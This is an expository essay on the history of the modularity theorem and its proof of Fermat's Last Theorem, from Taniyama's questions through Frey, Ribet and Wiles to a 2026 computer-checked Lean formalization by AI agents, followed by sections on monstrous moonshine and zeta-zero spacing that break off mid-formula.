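Taniyama's questions were numbers 12 and 13 in a list of 36 problems for the 1955 conference. In problem 12 he reasoned that if Hasse's conjecture holds for an elliptic curve, then by Hecke's work the curve's series must come from a function like a modular form, "of some special type". He asked whether one could prove Hasse's conjecture by finding that function. Problem 13 is about breaking modular curves (the surfaces on which modular forms are defined) into simpler pieces, and one can read it as the question of whether every elliptic curve is among those pieces.

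The reasoning was faulty. Taniyama's question covered elliptic curves over every number field, meaning the rational numbers enlarged by the roots of a polynomial, but Hecke's theorem applied only to the rational numbers. Even there it applied only to curves of conductor 1, and none exist, so the argument did not strictly work for any curve. Harris thinks Taniyama still deserves more credit than if he had announced the correct conjecture without a reason, although Harris admits that something about this conclusion feels wrong. He argues that mathematicians would not value a new speculation every week in the hope that one turned out to be right. They valued Taniyama's question because anyone who knew the background could see why he asked it.

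Taniyama died in 1958. By the early 1960s, Shimura had reached a bolder and simpler statement, that every elliptic curve over the rational numbers comes from an ordinary modular form. He already had a good deal of evidence from the converse, since he could construct an elliptic curve from any suitable modular form with rational coefficients. (Popular accounts sometimes mistake this easier direction for the conjecture.) At first he thought the conjecture might fail for elliptic curves produced by quaternion algebras, number systems where the order of multiplication matters. Then he realised that Eichler had shown that the series from these algebras already occur among those of ordinary modular forms, so the most promising source of counterexamples instead supported the conjecture.

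Shimura never published the conjecture. He told Serre and André Weil about it at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, most likely in 1964, and both were sceptical. Weil remarked that there are countably many objects on each side, which is true but gives little reason to expect a match.

The main theorem of Weil's eight-page 1967 paper extends Hecke's converse to higher levels. One symmetry is no longer enough there, so Weil required a collection of them, for the series itself and for variants whose coefficients are multiplied by certain repeating patterns. On the last page he wrote that one may suspect "with reasonable certainty" that the series of elliptic curves have these symmetries. He stopped short of conjecturing that every such curve is modular, calling the question still problematic and recommending it to the interested reader as an exercise.

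Weil's important addition was that the level of the form should equal the conductor of the curve. Gluing together all points of the half-plane that the symmetries of level N identify, and filling in the few missing points, gives a closed surface with as many holes as there are independent forms of that level. At level 11 the surface is a doughnut, so there is exactly one form. At every level up to 10, and at level 16, it is a sphere, so there are none. If Weil was right, no elliptic curve over the rationals could have a conductor below 11 or equal to 16. Serre heard about this from Weil in a Paris café in the summer of 1966 and went home to check. He knew of no curve with such a conductor, and within a few hours he was convinced.

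This was a real test, though it covered only a few small numbers. Larger tables followed, including those in a 1975 volume edited by Bryan Birch and Willem Kuyk, which lists elliptic curves of conductor up to 200 and data on modular forms. Twenty years later, Ribet was still using it to look up the discriminant of his example curve.

Number theorists also had a strong reason to want the conjecture to be true. In the early 1960s, Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had conjectured that the behavior of a curve's L-series at s = 1 determines how many points are needed to generate all the curve's rational points. At the time, mathematicians could prove only for special kinds of curve that the function defined by this series extends to s = 1. Modularity would guarantee this for every elliptic curve over the rationals.

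### Who deserves the credit

For nearly twenty years after Weil's paper, mathematicians usually called the map from a modular curve to an elliptic curve a "Weil uniformization". They then began to use different names, largely depending on their country. In 1988 Joseph Oesterlé lectured in Paris on how the "Taniyama–Weil" conjecture implies Fermat's Last Theorem, and his bibliography included no paper by Shimura. Ribet's *From the Taniyama-Shimura Conjecture to Fermat's Last Theorem* (1990), published in a French journal, outlined his own proof.

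Serge Lang argued in 1995 that Shimura deserved credit for the conjecture, using a reconstruction of who had said what to whom. He called Weil's remark about countability "stupid" and took it as evidence that Weil had not thought of the conjecture himself. Serre defended Weil's contribution, arguing that the conductor had made the conjecture checkable. Shimura was annoyed when Wiles credited Weil with "conceptual evidence". He wrote to Lang in 1999 that Weil's theorem would produce only a modular form, and that getting from that form back to a curve required Shimura's construction and a later theorem of Gerd Faltings.

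Harris considers the dispute unresolved. People disagree mostly about whether a conjecture should be named after whoever first raised the question, whoever first stated it correctly or whoever first gave a version that could be tested.

### From points of finite order to Fermat's equation

None of this work was aimed at Fermat's Last Theorem, which number theorists had largely stopped working on. In *The Way to the Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, Frey (2009) recalls a 1978 survey in which Harold Edwards wrote that the problem was not a subject of current research because nobody knew how to attack it. Frey adds that the methods that eventually worked were already available then, in another part of number theory.

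Around 1970, Yves Hellegouarch and Vadim Demyanenko independently connected Fermat's equation with elliptic curves. They studied rational points of finite order, which give zero when added to themselves enough times. On y² + y = x³ − x², for instance, (0, 0) has order 5. They showed that points of certain larger orders would lead to solutions of Fermat's equation. One such result, given in a review quoted by Dalawat (2013) in *Timeline for answer to Has Fermat's Last Theorem per se been used?*, concerns curves whose points of order 2 are all rational. If p belongs to a certain class of primes and Fermat's equation has no solutions for exponent p, then such a curve has no rational point of order p².

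This argument used Fermat's Last Theorem to study elliptic curves. McLarty explains in *Fermat's Last Theorem* that it was not much use for proving the theorem itself, since showing that no such points exist would rule out only one kind of counterexample. In the late 1970s, Barry Mazur settled the question about points without using Fermat's Last Theorem, by proving that a rational point of finite order on an elliptic curve over the rationals has order at most 10, or exactly 12.

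Mazur's theorem made much of Frey's research on the same question obsolete. But Frey found it exciting to turn the argument around, starting from a supposed solution of Fermat's equation and asking what sort of elliptic curve it would produce. McLarty credits him with publishing this first, in 1982, though Ribet says that Hellegouarch and others had noticed such constructions earlier. The curve is now often named after both Frey and Hellegouarch. In an unpublished 1985 manuscript, Frey argued that it could not be modular. He didn't have a proof, but he had found features of the curve that seemed incompatible with modularity.

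### The curve that a solution would produce

Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, where a, b and c are nonzero whole numbers. It is enough to consider prime exponents p of at least 5, because every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, and mathematicians had settled exponents 3 and 4 long before. One can divide out any common factor, and then exactly one of the three numbers is even. By moving terms across the equation and changing signs if necessary, one can arrange that b is even and a leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. Frey's curve is

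y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

The right-hand side is zero at x = 0, aᵖ and −bᵖ. Apart from signs, the differences between these roots are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ. Here aᵖ + bᵖ equals cᵖ, so all three differences are perfect p-th powers, which would not be expected for arbitrary a and b.

These differences determine the curve's discriminant, a number whose prime factors show where the curve becomes singular. For an equation of this shape, it is 16 times the product of the squared differences, which gives 16(abc)²ᵖ. The substitution x = 4X, y = 8Y + 4X leads to a smaller equation with whole-number coefficients and divides the discriminant by 2¹². The smallest possible discriminant, called the minimal discriminant, is therefore

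Δ = 2⁻⁸(abc)²ᵖ.

The conductor is much smaller. If an odd prime divides abc, it divides exactly one of a, b and c, so exactly two of the three roots coincide modulo that prime. The curve then crosses itself but has no sharp tip, which would require all three roots to coincide. The curve given by the smaller equation has no sharp tip modulo 2 either. Number theorists call such a curve semistable. Its conductor N contains each bad prime only once, so N is the product of the primes dividing abc.

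This combination is strange compared with what an ordinary sum produces. The sum 3 + 32 = 35, for example, gives the curve y² = x(x − 3)(x + 32) in the same way. Its conductor is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, and its minimal discriminant is (3 × 32 × 35)²/256 = 44,100, which is 210². For a solution of Fermat's equation with exponent 101, the discriminant would be at least N²⁰²/256, where N is the conductor. Number theorists had independent reasons to doubt that a discriminant could be so large compared with the conductor. One was a conjecture by Lucien Szpiro, which bounds the discriminant by a fixed power of the conductor.

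Frey's argument about modularity relied more on the factorisation of Δ than on its size. Every odd prime factor of Δ has an exponent divisible by p, which makes the next step possible.

### How Ribet lowered the level

Any elliptic curve has p² points with the property that adding p copies of the point gives zero. Apart from the point at infinity, their coordinates are algebraic numbers, which are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. A symmetry of the algebraic numbers rearranges those numbers while preserving addition and multiplication, for example by exchanging i and −i. Each symmetry therefore also rearranges the p² points, and a 2 × 2 matrix with entries modulo p describes the rearrangement. This assignment of matrices to symmetries is called a Galois representation. For every prime ℓ that divides neither p nor N, the matrices determine the remainder of a_ℓ on division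 by p, but not a_ℓ itself. Modular forms also give such matrices.

A prime ℓ at which the curve becomes singular normally affects the matrices, but Ribet explains an exception that Frey and Serre had noticed. In effect, the coordinates of the p² points involve the p-th root of a number that is divisible by ℓ exactly as often as Δ is. If ℓ divides Δ exactly twice, the root contains ℓ to the power 2/p, which is irrational, but if ℓ divides Δ exactly 2p times, the root contains only the integer ℓ². On Frey's curve, the exponent of every odd prime in Δ is a multiple of 2p, so these primes do not affect the matrices in this way, although the case of p itself requires a more technical version of the argument. The prime 2 still affects them, because the factor 2⁻⁸ reduces its exponent by 8, and p does not divide 8.

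In August 1985, Serre wrote to Jean-François Mestre with two precise conjectures that would complete Frey's argument. Roughly, suppose a modular form has level N, a prime ℓ divides N only once, and ℓ has no effect of this kind on the matrices modulo p. Then there should be another form, of level N/ℓ, whose coefficients have the same remainders modulo p, with finitely many exceptions. People expected this to be easy to prove and nicknamed it "epsilon", after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity.

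For example, the curve y² + xy = x³ + x² − 11x has conductor 33 = 3 × 11 and discriminant 3⁶ × 11². For p = 3, the exponent 6 is a multiple of p but the exponent 2 is not, so one should be able to remove the prime 3 from the level but not 11. (Here the prime to remove is p itself, but the rule about exponents is the same.) That leaves level 11, where the only form is the infinite product from the earlier example.

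| Prime ℓ | a_ℓ for the curve of conductor 33 | Coefficient of the form of level 11 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 5 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| 7 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| 13 | −2 | 4 | −6 |

The coefficients are different, but every difference is a multiple of 3.

Ribet proved what Frey's argument needed in 1986 and published the full proof in 1990. The proof was much harder than the nickname suggested. In the simplest case, he brings an extra prime q into the level and passes to a curve that comes from a quaternion algebra. Shimura had once suspected that such curves might produce counterexamples. Ribet then compares how this curve and the ordinary modular curves become singular modulo ℓ and modulo q. The argument also requires that no choice of coordinates makes all the matrices upper triangular. For Frey's curve, this follows from the work of Mazur that had ended the search for points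 of large order.

Suppose Frey's curve is modular. It then has a matching form of level N, the product of all the primes dividing abc. Ribet's theorem removes the odd primes from the level one at a time, each time giving a new form with the same remainders modulo p. (Its coefficients may be algebraic numbers instead of whole numbers, but remainders still make sense for them.) Removing all the odd primes leaves a form of level 2 whose first coefficient is 1. But the surface at level 2 is a sphere, so the only form there is the constant 0. This contradiction means Frey's curve cannot be modular. The argument connecting the modularity conjecture to Fermat is completed by the same fact about small levels that had persuaded Serre to believe the conjecture in 1966.

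Serre published a much broader conjecture in 1987, after Mestre's computer calculations convinced him that it was worth taking seriously. It predicts which modular form should produce any given system of 2 × 2 matrices that meets a few conditions. For the matrices of Frey's curve, it directly predicts a form of level 2, so it would have implied Fermat's Last Theorem without a separate proof that the curve is modular. But Ribet still thought the conjecture looked intractable in the mid-1990s, and Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger did not prove it until about twenty years after Serre published it.

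Ribet's theorem meant that a single counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would also refute the modularity conjecture, which number theorists had good reasons to believe. Mazur observed that Fermat's Last Theorem had no direct applications, even within number theory, whereas modularity was central to how number theorists thought about their subject. To prove Fermat's Last Theorem, it was now enough to show that every semistable elliptic curve over the rationals is modular, though few experts thought anyone was close to doing so.

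## How Wiles proved the link between elliptic curves and modular forms

According to the citation for Wiles's 2016 Abel Prize, many mathematicians in the 1980s believed that the modularity conjecture was "completely inaccessible". The curves that specialists had proved modular fell into finitely many types, where two curves are of the same type if they are the same over the complex numbers. The semistable curves alone fall into infinitely many types.

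Wiles began working on the proof in the late summer of 1986, as soon as he heard about Ribet's theorem. *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (Wiles, 1995) describes the next eight years in some detail, including the approaches that failed. Few published proofs come with such a record, and this one shows how Wiles got from a precisely stated link to a proof.

### Matrices from curves and matrices from forms

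Wiles did not compare elliptic curves with modular forms directly. He compared the Galois representations that they produce.

The level-lowering argument used matrices modulo p that come from an elliptic curve. For every whole number n greater than 1, matrices modulo n come in the same way from the points on the curve that give zero when n copies of them are added together. Ribet explains how this representation modulo n encodes the numbers a_ℓ. For every prime ℓ that divides neither n nor the conductor, there is a symmetry called a Frobenius element, which behaves like raising to the ℓ-th power modulo ℓ. This element is not unique, but every choice gives a matrix whose trace (the sum of the two diagonal entries) is a_ℓ modulo n and whose determinant is ℓ modulo n.

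One can check this by hand for n = 2. On the curve y² + y = x³ − x², the points of order 2 are those with 2y + 1 = 0, and their x-coordinates are the three roots of 4x³ − 4x² + 1. Modulo 2, a matrix that moves all three points in a cycle has trace 1, and a matrix that fixes at least one of them has trace 0. So a_ℓ should be odd when the cubic has no root modulo ℓ, and even otherwise. The cubic has no root modulo 3 or 5, and a₃ = −1 and a₅ = 1 are odd. Modulo 7 it has the root x = 6, and a₇ = −2 is even.

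Remainders modulo higher powers of a prime determine the numbers completely. For example, Hasse's bound allows a₇ to be any whole number from −5 to 5. If a₇ leaves remainder 1 modulo 3, the candidates are −5, −2, 1 and 4. If it also leaves remainder 7 modulo 9, only −2 is left. The representations modulo 3, 9, 27 and so on fit together into a single 3-adic representation. Its entries are 3-adic integers, which are endless sequences of compatible remainders modulo the powers of 3.

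Modular forms produce such matrices too. Eichler and Shimura showed how to attach a p-adic representation to a suitable modular form for every prime p, and Pierre Deligne later did the same for a wider class of forms. The representation's trace at ℓ is the coefficient of q^ℓ in the modular form. An elliptic curve is therefore modular exactly when its 3-adic representation comes from a modular form.

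This only restates the problem, because the known constructions all produce a representation from a form, and Wiles needed the reverse. He writes that conjectures about this direction had long been "part of the folklore" but had lacked any evidence.

### Why the proof starts at 3

Wiles first hoped to work with the prime 2. After several months he realised that he could use 3 instead, which he calls his first real breakthrough.

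There are 48 invertible 2 × 2 matrices modulo 3. Treating each matrix and its negative as the same leaves 24, which form the same group as the rearrangements of four objects. Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had proved that an irreducible representation of this kind comes from a modular form. (A representation is irreducible if no choice of coordinates makes all its matrices upper triangular.) Their method requires a group that can be built up in steps from commutative groups. The rearrangements of four objects have this property, which is also why there is a formula for the roots of an equation of degree four. Modulo 5, the corresponding group is the rearrangements of five objects, which lacks the property, so Wiles could not have started with matrices modulo 5.

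For a curve whose representation modulo 3 is irreducible, the theorem gives a modular form whose coefficients have the same remainders modulo 3 as the numbers a_ℓ. This form may not be the one that corresponds to the curve. In the earlier example of level lowering, the curve of conductor 33 agreed modulo 3 with the form of level 11, although the form that corresponds to it has level 33. Wiles still had to get from agreement modulo 3 to agreement modulo 9, 27 and every higher power of 3, possibly with a different form. The survey *Wiles' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* calls this step the Modular Lifting Conjecture.

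### The switch between 3 and 5

Some semistable curves, such as y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15, of conductor 19, have a reducible representation modulo 3. The point (5, 9) lies on this curve, since both sides equal 90, and has order 3. Every symmetry fixes this point because its coordinates are whole numbers, so in a suitable basis all the matrices modulo 3 are upper triangular. Wiles could not use the theorem of Langlands and Tunnell as a starting point for such a curve.

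He found a way around this in May 1993, after reading a construction in a paper by Mazur. Let E be a semistable curve whose representation modulo 3 is reducible. Its representation modulo 5 is then irreducible, because no semistable curve fails at both primes. The argument has four steps:

1. Find another elliptic curve E′ that has the same representation modulo 5 as E but an irreducible one modulo 3.
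2. Apply the theorem of Langlands and Tunnell to E′, then lift from 3, to show that E′ is modular.
3. Conclude that the representation modulo 5 comes from a modular form, because E′ does.
4. Lift from 5 to show that E is modular.

The curves that share E's representation modulo 5 form a family with one rational parameter, so there are infinitely many from which to choose E′. Only this part of the proof varies the elliptic curve, while the rest varies the representation.

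### Why R = T is enough

Both routes depend on lifting a representation modulo p that comes from a modular form. A lift is a representation with entries in the p-adic integers, or in a similar ring, that becomes the original one when its entries are reduced modulo p. Wiles allowed only lifts that could come from an elliptic curve of the relevant kind. For example, only finitely many primes may affect the matrices in the way that primes of bad reduction do, and the lift must satisfy a further condition at p. He had to show that every allowed lift comes from a modular form.

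Mazur had developed a theory, called deformation theory, that handles all the lifts together. It produces one ring, R, such that each allowed lift corresponds to exactly one map out of R that preserves addition and multiplication. A second ring, T, does the same for the modular lifts. It is built from the coefficients of all the modular forms whose representations agree with the original one modulo p. Since every modular lift is an allowed lift, there is a natural map from R onto T. If this map sends different elements of R to different elements of T, then R = T and every allowed lift is modular.

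The two forms of levels 11 and 33 from the level-lowering example illustrate this. If we allow levels that divide 33, T consists of all pairs (u, v) of 3-adic integers with the same remainder modulo 3. It has exactly two maps to the 3-adic integers, one giving u and the other v, which correspond to the two forms. Any third allowed lift would be a map out of R with no counterpart in T.

Nobody can list all the lifts in general, so Wiles needed an indirect test. He found it in the spring of 1991, and later called it the turning point of the whole proof. It compares two whole numbers:

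- **The congruence count** measures how closely a chosen modular form agrees with the other forms in T. In the example it is 3, because the two forms agree modulo 3 but not modulo 9.
- **The lifting count** measures how much room there is to vary the chosen lift. In the ring of pairs, choose the form of level 11. The elements that it sends to 0 are the pairs (0, v) with v a multiple of 3. Products of two such elements have v a multiple of 9. Treating elements as equal when they differ by such products leaves 3 possibilities, so the lifting count is also 3.

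The lifting count of R is never smaller than the congruence count of T, and if they are equal, then R = T. Suppose that in the example the form of level 33 did not exist but its matrices did. R would still be the ring of pairs, with a lifting count of 3, but T would be just the 3-adic integers, with a congruence count of 1. We could tell from the unequal counts that a lift had no modular form.

So Wiles only had to show that the lifting count of R is not too large. This number is the size of a Selmer group, which is related to the class groups that measure how badly unique factorisation fails. This turned the problem of matching elliptic curves with modular forms into one of bounding the size of a finite group, for which number theorists already had methods.

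### Where the ingredients came from

| Ingredient | Origin | Role in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity of matrices modulo 3 | Langlands and Tunnell, using the analysis of generalised modular forms | Gives the starting point |
| The ring R | Mazur's deformation theory, which he developed to understand families of representations that Haruzo Hida had constructed | Collects all allowed lifts |
| Congruences between forms of different levels | Hida and Ribet | Give the congruence count of T |
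| Selmer groups and carefully chosen extra primes | Iwasawa theory, which studies class groups in infinite towers of number fields | Bound the lifting count of R |
| A test for whether two rings are equal | Commutative algebra, including work by Ernst Kunz, John Tate and Alexander Grothendieck | Turns R = T into a comparison of two counts |
| Families of curves with the same matrices modulo 5 | Mazur's geometry of modular curves | Makes the switch between 3 and 5 possible |

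Wiles considered the main advance to be a "new and surprising link" between two traditions in number theory. One relates Galois representations to modular forms. The other interprets special values of L-series and goes back to Dirichlet's formula for class numbers. Proving the link between elliptic curves and modular forms required finding this second link, and tools transferred from commutative algebra helped to make it.

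His account partly supports the argument from breadth. Wiles found several of the ingredients by reading papers already in print. But Kunz's paper had caught his attention some years before he could use it. He first had to translate his problem into a statement about rings, and for a long time the new version looked no easier. Someone who had read every paper in commutative algebra in 1986 would not have known that a test for equality of rings was needed, because R and T were not yet part of the problem.

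### The gap of 1993

By 1991, Wiles had a partial method for bounding the Selmer group by allowing extra primes into the level. That August he learned of a new construction by Matthias Flach and set his own approach aside. He hoped to extend Flach's construction to an Euler system, a large family of related elements that would give exactly the bound he needed. By the autumn of 1992 he believed he had succeeded. The next spring he added the switch between 3 and 5, and he presented the proof in three lectures in Cambridge, England, on 21–23 June 1993.

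According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015), the journal's editor divided Wiles's 200-page manuscript among six reviewers. One of them, Nick Katz, spent two months going through his part line by line with Luc Illusie and emailed Wiles whenever they could not follow a step. In late August, one of Wiles's answers did not satisfy them. Wiles came to see that his construction of the Euler system was incomplete and possibly wrong.

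The rest of the proof was still valid. Ribet stressed in a lecture in August 1994 that, even without the Euler system, Wiles's methods had produced the first infinite collection of modular elliptic curves no two of which were isomorphic over the complex numbers. But the methods did not cover every semistable curve, so Fermat's Last Theorem was again unproved.

Richard Taylor, a former student of Wiles's, joined him in January 1994. They tried to repair the Euler system, then looked for a different argument using the prime 2, and were stuck again by the end of August. Taylor still thought the Euler system might be repairable. In September, Wiles took one last look at it, if only to work out exactly what was wrong. On 19 September he saw that the approach he had dropped in 1991 could be made to work.

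For each n, that approach uses a fixed number of extra primes that leave remainder 1 on division by pⁿ and meet a further condition that depends on the representation. When p = 3, candidates include 7 and 13 for n = 1, 19 and 37 for n = 2, and 109 and 163 for n = 3. Allowing these primes into the level enlarges both R and T, but the number of generators that R needs stays bounded. Wiles saw how to glue the enlarged versions of T for all n into one limiting ring, whose generators satisfy no equations. Removing the extra primes then imposes exactly as many equations as there are generators. Algebraists call the resulting ring a complete intersection, the property Wiles needed to prove R = T at the lowest possible level. His earlier comparison of counts extends the result to higher levels.

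The pieces had been available to Wiles for some time. He had used extra primes of this kind years earlier, in a proof about Iwasawa theory. The idea for the gluing came from Ehud de Shalit, who had explained a version of it to him at the conference where Wiles announced the flawed proof. In early 1994 Henri Darmon encouraged him to lecture on the older method, and while doing so Wiles switched to the right primes "almost unconsciously". But he gave the old method no further thought for months, because he believed the Euler system was the correct approach.

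Gowers's distinction between trying many ideas and digging into one is hard to apply here. Wiles dug into one problem for eight years, but he repaired the proof by returning to an idea he had abandoned and combining it with something he had heard since. A system that routinely retried its discarded approaches whenever it learned something new might have connected the two sooner. But it might not have had those approaches to retry, since Wiles had developed them himself.

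Wiles and Taylor checked the details over the next few days. The argument appeared in 1995 in two papers, one by Wiles and a shorter one by both.

### From elliptic curves to the Langlands program

Wiles thought his method was well suited to proving modularity for all elliptic curves over the rationals, and he was right. According to McLarty, modularity lifting and "a lot of skilled calculating" led to a proof of the full theorem within five years of Wiles's. Breuil, Conrad, Diamond and Taylor published it in 2001. Their paper's subtitle, "wild 3-adic exercises", refers to curves with especially complicated behaviour at the prime 3, which the earlier arguments could not handle.

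Modularity belongs to a family of correspondences called the Langlands program. Roughly, the program predicts that n × n matrix representations arising from geometry match automorphic forms, which generalise modular forms. The case n = 1 is class field theory, and elliptic curves belong to the case n = 2. In a 2016 lecture for Wiles's Abel Prize, Darmon described modularity as a centrepiece of the program, which others have called a "grand unified theory" of mathematics.

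The program also gave Wiles his starting point, the theorem of Langlands and Tunnell, which was one of its early successes. In turn, modularity lifting gave researchers a general way to prove further cases. They find a prime at which the representation is already known to be modular, then prove that R = T. They have also used this method beyond the rational numbers. In 2023, as Quanta Magazine reported, Ana Caraiani and James Newton extended modularity to elliptic curves in an imaginary number system.

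Mathematicians have also studied modularity for abelian surfaces, two-dimensional shapes whose points can be added like those of elliptic curves. Many of these surfaces come from equations y² = f(x) where f has degree 5, and their representations use 4 × 4 matrices. *Modularity theorems for abelian surfaces* (Boxer, Calegari and colleagues, 2025) proves modularity for a large class of them. The theorem requires the representation modulo 3 to be about as large as possible and the surface to behave well modulo 2 and modulo 3. These conditions hold for 11,743 of the 66,158 curves of the relevant type in a standard database, about 18 percent. The team's earlier theorem covered infinitely many surfaces but, by any reasonable way of counting, 0 percent of them.

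They openly model their strategy on Wiles's. Given a surface A, they find another surface B that has the same representation modulo 3 and a representation modulo 2 simple enough for known theorems to apply. They prove that B is modular by lifting modularity from its representation modulo 2. It follows that the representation modulo 3 it shares with A is modular, and they lift modularity from that representation to A.

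Even with Wiles's proof as a template, extending the correspondence by one dimension thirty years later required substantial new theory. The known theorems provided a form of the wrong weight, a number that describes how a form behaves under its symmetries, and the team did not know how to convert it directly. They instead used lifting theorems to produce a p-adic form, a kind of limit of ordinary forms. Such a limit need not be an ordinary form itself, so they had to prove that theirs was. The method for proving this came from Lue Pan's work on modular curves, and adapting it to surfaces took up much of a paper of more than 220 pages.

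### The computer-checked proof of 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude wrote the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer has checked. People had expected this to take years. Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London leads a project, funded for five years from 2024, to formalise a modern version of the proof in Lean. The goal of the first phase is only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s.

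Claude's proof took eleven days, from 7 to 17 August. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also runs a group at Columbia University, started the project. Earlier attempts had failed because the AI agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and Shuze Chen built with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha (DAPLab, 2026). The platform keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which others. An agent can prove one statement by assuming the statements it depends on, while other agents work on those. *Prove2Me* (2026) presents this as a way to let more people take part in formalisation, which has so far required expertise in both the mathematics and the software.

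Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the formalization contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. It builds on Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and is more than five times as long. The agents produced about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words). People contributed only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional encouragement or advice about priorities, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon.

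The agents followed Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's 1995 exposition of Wiles's proof. They proved the switch between 3 and 5 by the second day, the part of Mazur's work that the argument needs on the fifth, and the required case of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem on the last morning. That evening they proved the final open statement, and within a minute R = T, Ribet's theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem all followed. Lean accepted the whole proof with only its three standard axioms, and so did a separately written checker. Buzzard also compiled and checked the proof himself.

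The formal proof is large but contains almost no new mathematics about Fermat's Last Theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard writes that mathematically it "tells us essentially nothing", because he was already 99.9 percent sure of the theorem and the formal proof faithfully follows the early literature. Anthropic likewise describes the verification as the novel part. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026), Asher used AI agents to compare selected parts of the code with the original papers. He found that both use the same overall strategy, but the code narrows many intermediate theorems to what is needed for Frey's curve. He found no mathematical error in either version.

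Claude started after the last of the four stages of work on a link. Others had already asked the question, stated the conjecture, tested it and proved it. They had also invented R and T and published the order of the steps in the proof. The run therefore doesn't show that a model could have discovered any of this.

It is better evidence on whether models can keep a very long argument coherent across many fields, since this one combines algebra, geometry, harmonic analysis and number theory. The exposition also left a good deal for the agents to work out. On the fifth day, for example, one of them had to classify objects called line bundles on a curve made of two lines glued together at several points. It got stuck using a geometric approach, then recalled a theorem of John Milnor's about gluing algebraic structures, which gave the classification directly. This was a small tool transfer, and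 the agent thought of the tool itself. Agents also checked one another's statements before trying to prove them and caught several that were false. On Gowers's account, though, a published outline removes most of the difficulty, because the agents could aim at a known intermediate theorem instead of searching for one.

The form of the proof also bears on the argument from new theory. One suggestion was that people invent general concepts partly because they cannot remember everything, whereas a model has less need to compress information. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word repeats of statements in other files, and more than 300 files restate the same basic lemma. Prove2Me encourages this by having agents prove each theorem separately, so the repetition may reflect the platform more than the model. But the code's versions of the theorems of Ribet, Mazur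 and Wiles are also too narrow for general use. This is one reason Buzzard's project is continuing. He had promised to add general definitions to Mathlib and to create a document in which people can explore the modern proof, and the 13 million lines of code provide neither.

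## Other breakthroughs that came from linking distant fields

Mathematicians took 46 years to get from Taniyama's question to a full proof of modularity. The timescale has varied widely for other famous links. The Jones polynomial, which connects operator algebras with knots, appeared eight days after a meeting between specialists in the two fields. A link between the zeta function and random matrices is still unproved after more than fifty years.

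### Monstrous moonshine

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as primes are of whole numbers. All but 26 belong to infinite families. The largest of the 26 is the Monster, which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess predicted it in 1973, and Griess constructed it in 1980. Apart from the trivial case, where every element becomes the number 1, the smallest matrices that can represent its elements have 196,883 rows and columns.

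In 1978, as *John Keith Stuart McKay* (2023) recounts, John Conway showed this number to John McKay. It reminded McKay of the j-function, which gives each elliptic curve over the complex numbers a number that identifies it. Without its constant term, the function's series is

J = 1/q + 196,884q + 21,493,760q² + 864,299,970q³ + …

McKay pointed out that 196,884 = 196,883 + 1. Conway called this "moonshine", slang for a crazy idea.

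He had reason to be sceptical. Suppose two fields each have a thousand well-known six-digit numbers. That makes a million pairs, and even if the numbers were random, about three pairs would differ by at most one. But Gannon, in *Monstrous Moonshine*, explains that the next coefficients soon rule out coincidence. The next sizes of matrices for the Monster, leaving out those that split into smaller ones, are 21,296,876 and 842,609,326, and

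21,493,760 = 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1,

864,299,970 = 842,609,326 + 21,296,876 + 2 × 196,883 + 2 × 1.

An earlier hint came from Andrew Ogg in 1975. For each prime p, modular forms of level p are defined on a surface, and gluing together the pairs of points that a certain extra symmetry swaps gives a new surface. Ogg noticed that the new surface is a sphere for exactly fifteen primes, from 2 to 71, and that these are the primes that divide the number of elements in the Monster.

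If the coefficients of J are sizes of matrices, then the Monster should act on an infinite sequence of spaces with those dimensions. John Thompson suggested looking at the traces of the matrices as well as their sizes, which gives a series for each element of the Monster. In 1979 Conway and Simon Norton specified a surface for each element, each one a sphere, and conjectured that the element's series is a function on that surface from which every other function of the same kind can be built as a ratio of polynomials.

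The proof needed objects that no one had defined in 1978. Igor Frenkel, James Lepowsky and Arne Meurman built the sequence of spaces as a vertex operator algebra, a structure with infinitely many products, using operators that physicists had introduced in string theory. Richard Borcherds then invented a new class of Lie algebras and used one of them to derive relations between the coefficients. For J, one relation is a₄ = a₃ + (a₁² − a₁)/2, where aₙ is the coefficient of qⁿ. It gives a₄ = 864,299,970 + (196,884 × 196,883)/2 = 20,245,856,256, which is the correct value. Because such relations determine a whole series from a few coefficients, Borcherds could finish the proof in 1992 by checking five coefficients for each type of element.

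That was fourteen years after McKay's remark. Gannon notes that the final check gave little insight into why the surfaces are spheres, although others later found a more conceptual argument. It is still unclear why this particular group has the property.

A computer has since checked part of the result. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes connecting a Lean library on vertex operator algebras with another on finite simple groups. Both contained the algebra from which Griess built the Monster, but in different coordinates, so connecting them required a proof that the two versions matched. The resulting theorem covers J and the Monster as a whole. A later release of one library treats the series for individual elements, but it does not prove that their surfaces are the ones Conway and Norton named.

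### The spacing of the zeta function's zeros

The zeta function begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to other complex numbers s. Its zeros give detailed information about how the primes are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of the zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single vertical line.

Around 1972 Hugh Montgomery was trying to prove that neighbouring zeros are sometimes less than half the average distance apart. He did not succeed, according to *L-functions and random matrices*, but the work led him to a conjecture about all the distances between zeros. Rescale the line so that the average gap is 1. Then the average number of zeros between distance a and distance b above a given zero should be

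∫ₐᵇ (1 − (sin πr / πr)²) dr.

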